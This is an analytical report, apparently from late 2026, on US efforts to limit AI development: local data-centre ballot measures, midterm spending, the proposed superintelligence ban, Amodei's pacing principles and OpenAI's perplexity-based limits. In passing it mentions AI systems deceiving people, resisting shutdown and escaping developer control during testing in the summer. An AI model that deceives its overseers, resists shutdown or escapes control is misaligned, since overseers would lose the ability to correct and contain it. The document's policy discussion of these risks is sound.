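Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted 41 local ballot measures on 3 November for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. Voters favoured limits in 40 of them, and in all six held earlier in the year. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for large industrial projects. Four of those 46 measures were in Wilmington, Ohio, so fewer than 46 communities voted for limits.

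Sanders's description of what the voters decided is also too strong. The 40 results of 3 November break down as follows:

| What voters decided | Measures |
|---|---|
| Full or partial ban | 17 |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Zoning rules, or a public vote on large projects | 4 |
| Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 |
| Refusal to rezone land, permit a new use or accept negotiating terms | 6 |
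| Non-binding opinion against data centres | 9 |

Half of the 40 data-centre measures banned or paused construction, and nearly a quarter have no legal force. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that nearly 80% of voters in Joliet, Illinois, backed restrictions on data centres, but every Illinois measure in Ballotpedia's breakdown was non-binding. The New Republic's headline *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) overstates the results further, because only towns and counties in those states voted, not whole states.

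About 77% of voters favoured restrictions, even though the industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to an activist group cited by Capital B. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, put the total at 265,967 votes. That is less than 0.3% of the electorate in a typical midterm, and many of the votes came from places where a company already wanted to build. But opposition extends beyond those places. In an August survey by the news site Heatmap, 75% of respondents opposed data centres in their own communities.

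Many of the limits still allow a good deal of AI computing. The most common kind in the Midwest caps a site's electrical demand at 25 megawatts, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). If each advanced chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, a site at that limit could run about 18,000 chips. That site could finish the opening section's example training run, which exceeds the EU's compute threshold, in about 58 days. The cap would still rule out the largest AI sites, which draw hundreds of megawatts. State law often protects projects that already have approval.

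### Texas and the power grid

A state can do more than a town because it can control access to electricity. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott paused all new data-centre connections to the power grid during an energy audit, after encouraging companies to build there. Slade and colleagues report that the state has more than 400 data centres, which use 8% of its power. A company can avoid a town's ban by building in the next town, but a pause on grid connections affects it almost everywhere in the state. The company could generate its own power on site, but that takes time and usually means burning gas.

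Despite the pause, Abbott lost in November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who promised an immediate statewide moratorium on approvals and construction. She may need the legislature's help to impose one, and Republicans kept the Texas Senate. Amy Acton, who won the Ohio governorship, also supported a statewide moratorium during her campaign. Oregon has paused certain permits for new and expanded data centres.

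Abbott's audit was about whether the grid could handle the load. It applied regardless of what the connected computers would do, so a data center for streaming films would have to wait as long as one for training frontier models.

### Bills, water and noise

Most people who vote against data centres seem to have similarly practical reasons. Slade and colleagues report that Gallup found about 70% of Americans opposed them, and that 72% of respondents cited environmental or quality-of-life concerns. Jamil Davis, who organises Black voters in northern Florida, told Capital B that people on their doorsteps kept raising utility bills and data centres. He regards the choice of sites as environmental racism, because companies often build in Black communities that already suffer from pollution. Campaigners in Memphis made the same complaint about Musk's data centres there.

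The wording of the measures fits these motives. Some set limits in megawatts, acres or gallons of water, and none in Ballotpedia's breakdown is based on a model's capability. One in Kansas puts a ten-year ban on sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. A developer that paid for its own power plant and recycled its water, roughly as National Law Review advises, could meet many of the objections without slowing its research.

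Fear of advanced AI probably adds to the opposition. In the ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos survey, about two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centres anywhere in the country, and only somewhat more opposed them in their own communities. If people cared only about local noise and water, the gap should be larger. But data centres can raise electricity prices across a whole region, so opposition to distant ones does not prove that people fear superintelligence.

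### Do local refusals reduce computing power?

So far the refusals have probably moved and delayed construction more than reduced it. Sunbury, Ohio, voted for a 25-megawatt limit that blocks a $2 billion data centre Amazon had planned to start building in 2028, according to Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*. If each of the 20 bans and pauses and the six refusals of 3 November had blocked a project of that size, the total would be $52 billion, about a tenth of the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners said in January 2025 they would invest in data centres over four years. That figure is almost certainly too high, because some of those towns had no such project and Amazon has more than a year to find another site for the one in Sunbury.

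Refusals can still raise costs, because a company has to find new land, apply again and wait for a power connection, which may take years. National Law Review expects approved and operating sites to become more valuable as new ones become harder to build. That would favour companies that already own large sites, including the leading AI developers. These companies could also respond to a shortage of computing power by putting training ahead of customers, which would slow the adoption of AI before it slowed development.

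Statewide moratoria would be more serious. Slade and colleagues, who write for a news outlet that supports the campaign, count six newly elected or re-elected governors who back one. They say 41% of the country's planned data centres are at risk. If all six governors acted, developers might run short of places with spare electricity and build more abroad. In November President Trump threatened to penalise American companies that did so.

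### The fight over AI in the midterms

AI companies and their critics had both put money into the elections. Two networks of political committees spent the most, and both got much of their funding from the technology industry.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and Dario Amodei |
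| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |
| Race of Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Anthropic had supplied half of the $80 million that Public First Action raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). The donations add to the suspicion that Anthropic wants rules that suit it, but they also helped candidates whose laws would bind the company.

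Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Its best-known victory came in June, when Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary in Manhattan. That victory cost it a planned $25 million donation, which Brockman withdrew because OpenAI employees objected so strongly. Both networks then largely avoided the general election. An analysis by *The Intercept*, cited by HR News, found that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries and that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

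Elon Musk spent at least $445 million, far more than either network, mostly to support Republicans. About half of it went to Texas, where his preferred candidates lost. In September he had endorsed Amodei's call for slower AI, so his donations are a poor measure of support for any particular pace of AI development.

Several Democrats campaigned against the industry itself. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and won his seat. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes similar campaigns in Texas, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. Slade and colleagues count at least 47 successful candidates for Congress who had supported a federal moratorium on data centres, including 17 who took seats from the other party.

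It is hard to say how many of these candidates won because of AI. Democrats gained more than 260 state legislative seats and won races that had little to do with data centres. Voters often punish the president's party in midterms, and high electricity prices would have hurt Republicans even if nobody blamed AI for them. In South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points, Senator Darline Graham lost despite $4.8 million from committees friendly to the AI industry, but her defeat does not show that voters rejected her over AI.

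### What changes in Congress

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. The new House members include Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who championed AI regulation in Colorado. They know how to write such laws and how the industry fights them. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear agreement on what a federal law should contain or whether it should override state laws. Proposals range from mandatory reporting of incidents to Sanders's permanent ban on superintelligence.

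Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will have to win over some Republicans. They would then need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Blocking a law therefore takes far fewer allies in Congress than passing one. Leading the Future's spokesman has already reminded supporters of regulation of the 60-vote requirement.

Investigations are easier than passing laws, because a committee with a Democratic majority can demand documents and summon executives without 60 votes or the President's consent. Senator Ed Markey said technology executives would "need to plant new forests" to supply the paper for the subpoenas. Congress could use the subpoenas to find out how much of their research the companies have already handed over to AI, which no American law requires them to disclose.

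## Bills to ban, pause or pace advanced AI, September to December 2026

Between September and December 2026, before the new Democratic majorities had taken office, some members of Congress and the two leading developers proposed plans ranging from voluntary guidelines to a permanent ban with prison terms. None had become law by 4 December. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

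### A ban, a pause and a new department

The strictest plan is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They announced it on 3 September, citing the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called its support in Congress unclear. The bill still had no number when they unveiled it on 23 September, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). With so little time left in this Congress, they will almost certainly have to reintroduce it in 2027.

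The bill that Sanders and Casar summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. It would also pause development of "advanced AI" until a new federal regulator was running and had clear rules for reviewing models. In March, Sanders introduced a bill with a similar condition, which would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026).

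The regulator would be a Department of Artificial Intelligence, with a seat in the cabinet and a board of expert advisers. Developers would have to send it their plans before development and get its approval before releasing a model to the public. Officials would monitor frontier systems at every stage, oversee the removal of abilities such as resisting shutdown, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. This licensing system would cover the unreleased models that European law may not reach.

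The pause has no end date, so its length depends on how fast the government can build a department. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers two years after the AI Act entered into force, even though it already had staff and offices. A president could end the pause quickly by appointing a secretary to write lax rules, or prolong it by letting the rules take years.

A company that broke the ban or the pause would face the "corporate death penalty" (dissolution by the government), and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar compare this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. For a company worth $1 trillion, even a 1% chance of dissolution is an expected loss of $10 billion, far more than any fine in the laws of the EU or the states. But prosecutors may hesitate to use such a penalty. They have often preferred to settle with large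 companies since 2002, when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after a criminal conviction that the Supreme Court overturned three years later.

### Would the ban cover a model people already use?

The summary defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across a broad range of domains", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

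Campaigners usually define superintelligence as AI that exceeds people in nearly all cognitive tasks. The bill's definition requires only that AI match people across a broad range of tasks, which is closer to what the industry calls artificial general intelligence.

Claude Mythos 5, which the US government briefly restricted in June, writes software, finds security flaws and answers questions in law, medicine and mathematics better than most adults can. If "human" performance means an average adult's, the model arguably meets the definition already, and the department would have to supervise its destruction. The model probably falls short if the standard is expert performance. Teams of human researchers regularly build new AI models, but Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei's view that AI cannot yet build its own successor without people.

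The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Today's models can already deceive people, as Amodei said in September. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs, so he presumably intends the ban to have a higher threshold than that.

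Courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, and a 20-year sentence would make judges especially careful. The sponsors could avoid most of the difficulty by adding a list of tests or a compute threshold, like the cap in MIRI's draft treaty. They would then have to decide whether to ban models that are already on sale.

Some people who worry about superintelligence think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking the danger seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

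### Amodei's outline for a law

On 30 November Amodei published the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which sets out five principles for a federal law. In a June essay he had explained why Anthropic earlier supported only transparency laws such as California's. He argued that rules written before anyone understood the risks might have created useless paperwork and missed the real dangers, and that disclosures would give lawmakers the evidence to write better rules later. He now thinks Congress should write those rules.

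Developers would have to assess risks before training a new model, using it internally or selling it, and report serious incidents publicly. Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine the models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that a regulator could forbid the release of a model that proved too dangerous. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators, as Anthropic already does.

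The other two principles deal directly with pace. Under one, a frontier model much more capable than earlier ones could not be used to improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days. Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* quotes Amodei as saying a qualified agency could extend this period substantially. Under the other, the government could block the training or deployment of models that crossed certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security had improved to match.

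Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could be stricter. A company would still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness, even if it had obeyed every rule. So if the federal agency were weak, state attorneys general and injured people could still go to court.

A draft bill from Anthropic, which became public earlier in the autumn, is narrower. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, which follows a report by Politico, the government could block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could bring the case, and only federal judges in Washington, D.C.,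 could order the halt.

A model that is very good at designing its successor might not put anyone in imminent danger, so the draft gives the government little power to do what Amodei's essay recommends. Lawmakers have good reason to ask which version Anthropic's lobbyists would support.

Even the broader version could be weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports the principles but doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that would be hard for a determined company to game. He says Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept a separate policy that it treats as the real one. Testing has the same weakness, since the large laboratories already test their models and what matters is whether a bad result stops anything. A clear power to refuse permission would solve much of this, as long as someone other than the developer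 decided what counts as passing.

### What Anthropic did without a law

Anthropic announced on the same day that it had postponed pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Dozens of technical staff had moved to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others were to follow, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). UA.News reports that the company now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

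Anthropic also chose a waiting period for itself, much shorter than the one it wants Congress to impose. For 14 days after training ends, a model that advances the frontier may not work on future models, except for safety research. Freedom Bunker describes the rule as already in force, but InfoCom says Anthropic plans to try it out.

Freedom Bunker also reports that Anthropic paused new frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse. Customers would not notice the pause for some time because, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier that month.

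Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on 19 November. Its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the delay, the Associated Press reported. This is weak evidence, because it covers one day and the price was recovering from a fall the week before. But it does not support the idea that slowing down will lower any company's share price.

### What a delay buys

METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete gives a rough way to compare these delays. Suppose that this length doubles every four months, or 122 days, which is about the rate that several groups estimated in 2026. Over d days it grows by a factor of

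growth = 2^(d/122)

If progress stopped completely for that time, the growth would arrive d days late. The last column shows the task length that a model capable of 16-hour tasks would have reached without the delay.

| Delay | Growth postponed | Task length without the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's wait) | 1.08 times | 17.3 hours |
| 6 weeks (Anthropic's delay in pre-training) | 1.27 times | 20.3 hours |
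| 60 days (Amodei's lower figure) | 1.41 times | 22.5 hours |
| 90 days (Amodei's higher figure) | 1.67 times | 26.7 hours |

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR examined Anthropic's internal data in the autumn and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. If the doubling time fell to two months, a 90-day halt would postpone 2.8-fold growth.

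None of these measures stops all progress, so the table gives the most each could achieve. Anthropic postponed one training run, but its smaller research projects continue, and Amodei concedes they will make up part of the lost time. The company can also keep improving its existing models through post-training, and the postponed run may go better in January because of what researchers learned while they waited.

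The waiting period stops even less, because a laboratory can keep using people and older models for research. If a new model would make research s times as fast as the old one did, a wait of W days costs

time lost = W × (1 − 1/s)

If a new model speeds up research by 25% (s = 1.25), a 90-day wait sets the laboratory back 18 days. That postpones growth by a factor of 1.11 rather than 1.67. Anthropic's 14-day wait would set the laboratory back less than three days. The 90-day wait would set it back 45 days if the new model doubled the speed of research, and 81 days if it made research ten times as fast.

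A waiting period therefore hardly affects a laboratory whose models help only a little with research, and slows one down most when AI is starting to do the research by itself. This fits Amodei's description of the rule as a "control rod" for the AI automation loop, which Gupta quotes in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. The waiting period also gives people a few months to study a new model before it shapes the next one, and that may be worth more than the lost research time.

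A company could avoid the wait by improving its models in many steps, each too small to count as a significant advance. If the law copied Anthropic's exemption, the company could also label a project as safety research, since a method that makes a model follow instructions better usually makes it more useful too. Embedded evaluators could check which models a research team was using, but they would also have to judge the purpose of the work.

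### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly well-behaved AI if it was far beyond their understanding. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future.

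To place the thresholds, they suggest using a measure called perplexity alongside other tests. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had made the case for it on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token in a text. To measure perplexity, researchers show the model text that they kept out of its training data, and record the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. Over N tokens,

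log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, its log-perplexity is about 0.92 and its perplexity about 2.5. This means its average uncertainty is the same as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

| Log-perplexity on OpenAI's main test set | Perplexity | What OpenAI observed |
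|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 (a later model) | 2.1 | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Not yet known |

These figures come from Pachocki's post and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. Pachocki expects new abilities in the lowest range but does not know what they will be. He thinks AI could produce an "avalanche" of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027.

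Unlike a limit on training compute, a limit based on perplexity would not become weaker as algorithms improve, because better algorithms also lower a model's perplexity. Developers can often predict perplexity before a large training run. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had forecast GPT-4's final result from runs that used no more than a ten-thousandth of its compute.

Mint's *Explained* sets out four weaknesses that Pachocki himself lists. Developers use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. The score does not correspond to any task that people care about. It does not measure what models gain after pre-training, above all from step-by-step reasoning. And nobody knows the lowest possible score, because text is never fully predictable. As models approach that minimum, Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to bring larger jumps in intelligence,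 so regulators would find it hard to space the thresholds.

The most serious problem with a perplexity limit is that models can improve after pre-training. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same although nearly three years separate them. The exception in that period was GPT-4.5, a larger model with a better score. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed almost everything else OpenAI added, including its reasoning models. A company close to the limit could also keep improving its models by stopping pre-training early and putting its effort into later stages. The "other evaluations" in OpenAI's proposal would have to catch this, but OpenAI has not specified them.

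Others in the industry also have doubts. Google DeepMind researchers say that a low score does not prove a model is accurate, and Microsoft's AI chief says that laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. An agreed test set and a shared way of counting tokens could make the scores easier to compare. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures because part of the test material is its internal code, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

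Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, which today partly means reading the reasoning it writes out as it works. They do not say what score would meet the threshold, who would carry out the test, or what would happen to a company that went ahead anyway.

They also give governments no role. They call the question of how far AI should exceed human intelligence one "that society must answer", but developers would set the standards by agreement. Such an agreement could conflict with antitrust law, as could Amodei's plan for companies to coordinate. OpenAI asked for mandatory federal testing in June, so it does not oppose regulation in general, but in this essay it proposed a limit without naming anyone who could enforce it. A legislature could make the limit enforceable by adopting a perplexity threshold and giving an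 agency the power to test models against it.

### Objections from the industry, and from the other side

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on technology, mocked Amodei in August for wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Drug companies are a fair example, as a standard US review of a new medicine takes about ten months, several times longer than Amodei's proposed wait. But a slow agency could do more damage in AI, where a model can be out of date before the agency gets to its application. Ending the wait at a set deadline, unless the agency gives reasons for extending it, would deal with much of this problem.

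Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but says nothing about controlling the officials who would have power over it. He also thinks regulation would let incumbent laboratories with "armies of lawyers" write the rules and keep others out. His worry about officials has some basis, because in June the government cut off access to Anthropic's models without publishing its evidence. But it did so under an export law with no criteria for AI models. A statute with published thresholds and a right of appeal would leave officials less room for arbitrary decisions than they have now.

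Rivals may also carry on while others wait. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that one of its managers spoke in September of "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Rivals' progress is a problem for a company that delays alone, but it supports the case for a law, which would also bind Google.

A US law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If each new model doubled the speed of research, a 90-day wait would use up a six-month lead in four generations, assuming Chinese developers did not depend on copying American models. If each model sped up research by 25%, it would take ten generations. The Sanders and Casar bill puts the lead at much greater risk, because a two-year pause could outlast it entirely. The bill's sponsors want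 the government to seek a worldwide ban and to use export controls in the meantime, but the pause would start without other countries' agreement.

People who want a ban consider Amodei's outline too weak. On the day it appeared, Casar wrote, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," and said Congress must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. His answer would show whether he and Casar disagree about China or about the technology itself.

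### Milder bills and the search for a compromise

In July, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed giving the government the right to shut down AI models. Companies would have to report incidents and prepare responses ranging from an initial slowdown to a complete shutdown, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). Lieu thought it embarrassing that the Commerce Department had to use an export law to restrict Anthropic's models in June.

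Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, are sponsoring the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would direct the federal standards institute to publish guidelines on how organisations can deploy AI agents safely, but following them would be voluntary, as Common Dreams reported in September. The guidelines would also have done little about the summer's escapes, because those happened while the developers were testing their own models, not during deployment.

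| Plan | What would stop or wait | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence for good; advanced AI until rules exist | New federal department |
| Amodei's outline | Models that fail tests or outrun safeguards; use of a new model in AI research for 60 to 90 days | Government agencies, with licensed testers |
| OpenAI's essay | Models beyond an agreed threshold, until safeguards are sufficient | Developers, by agreement |
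| Lieu's bill | Models involved in serious incidents | Federal government |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Nothing | Each organisation |

AP reported on 4 December that the leading ideas in Congress included federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models and a mandatory "kill switch". Some Republicans had joined Democrats in proposing to slow AI development. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested that Democrats align their bills with the White House's March legislative framework, which covers children, electricity costs, copyright, censorship and education. Trump might sign a bill based on that framework, but those subjects have little to do with how fast laboratories train new models.

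Outside Congress, a group called Irreplaceable started a campaign that week to halt all frontier AI development, with a budget of more than $1 million. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a halt would give a slow legislature time to write good laws. The group models itself on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding nuclear freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected it.

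### The chip bills in the defence act

The bills with the best chance of passing in 2026 would slow AI development in China. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked Congress to pass three of them, the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act (The National, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update*, 2026). Together, they would tighten limits on the chipmaking equipment China can buy, ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, and require closer tracking of Nvidia's AI chips abroad. OpenAI also supports the three bills.

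As of 30 November, lawmakers were negotiating whether to include the three bills in the annual defence legislation, which must pass by the end of the year, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. Inclusion would give the bills a route to passage that no frontier safety bill has, because the president could not veto them without also vetoing the defence budget. Members of Congress had also grown more concerned about Nvidia's compliance with existing controls, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced questions from lawmakers in early December.

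The Blackwell ban would change less than it appears to, because officials already presume that they will refuse licences for chips as powerful as the B200, a Blackwell chip. For 18 months, the statute would prevent the administration from reversing that policy, as it reversed its policy on the H200 in December 2025. The H200 is an older design, so a ban limited to Blackwell chips would not stop H200 sales.

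Amodei thinks the controls make a slowdown at home feasible, since a longer lead over China gives American companies more time to be careful. But none of the three measures restricts American training, so the companies could speed up instead. The tracking requirement could still help a later agreement, because it would start a record of where Nvidia's exported chips are, which inspectors would need to check compliance with a compute limit.
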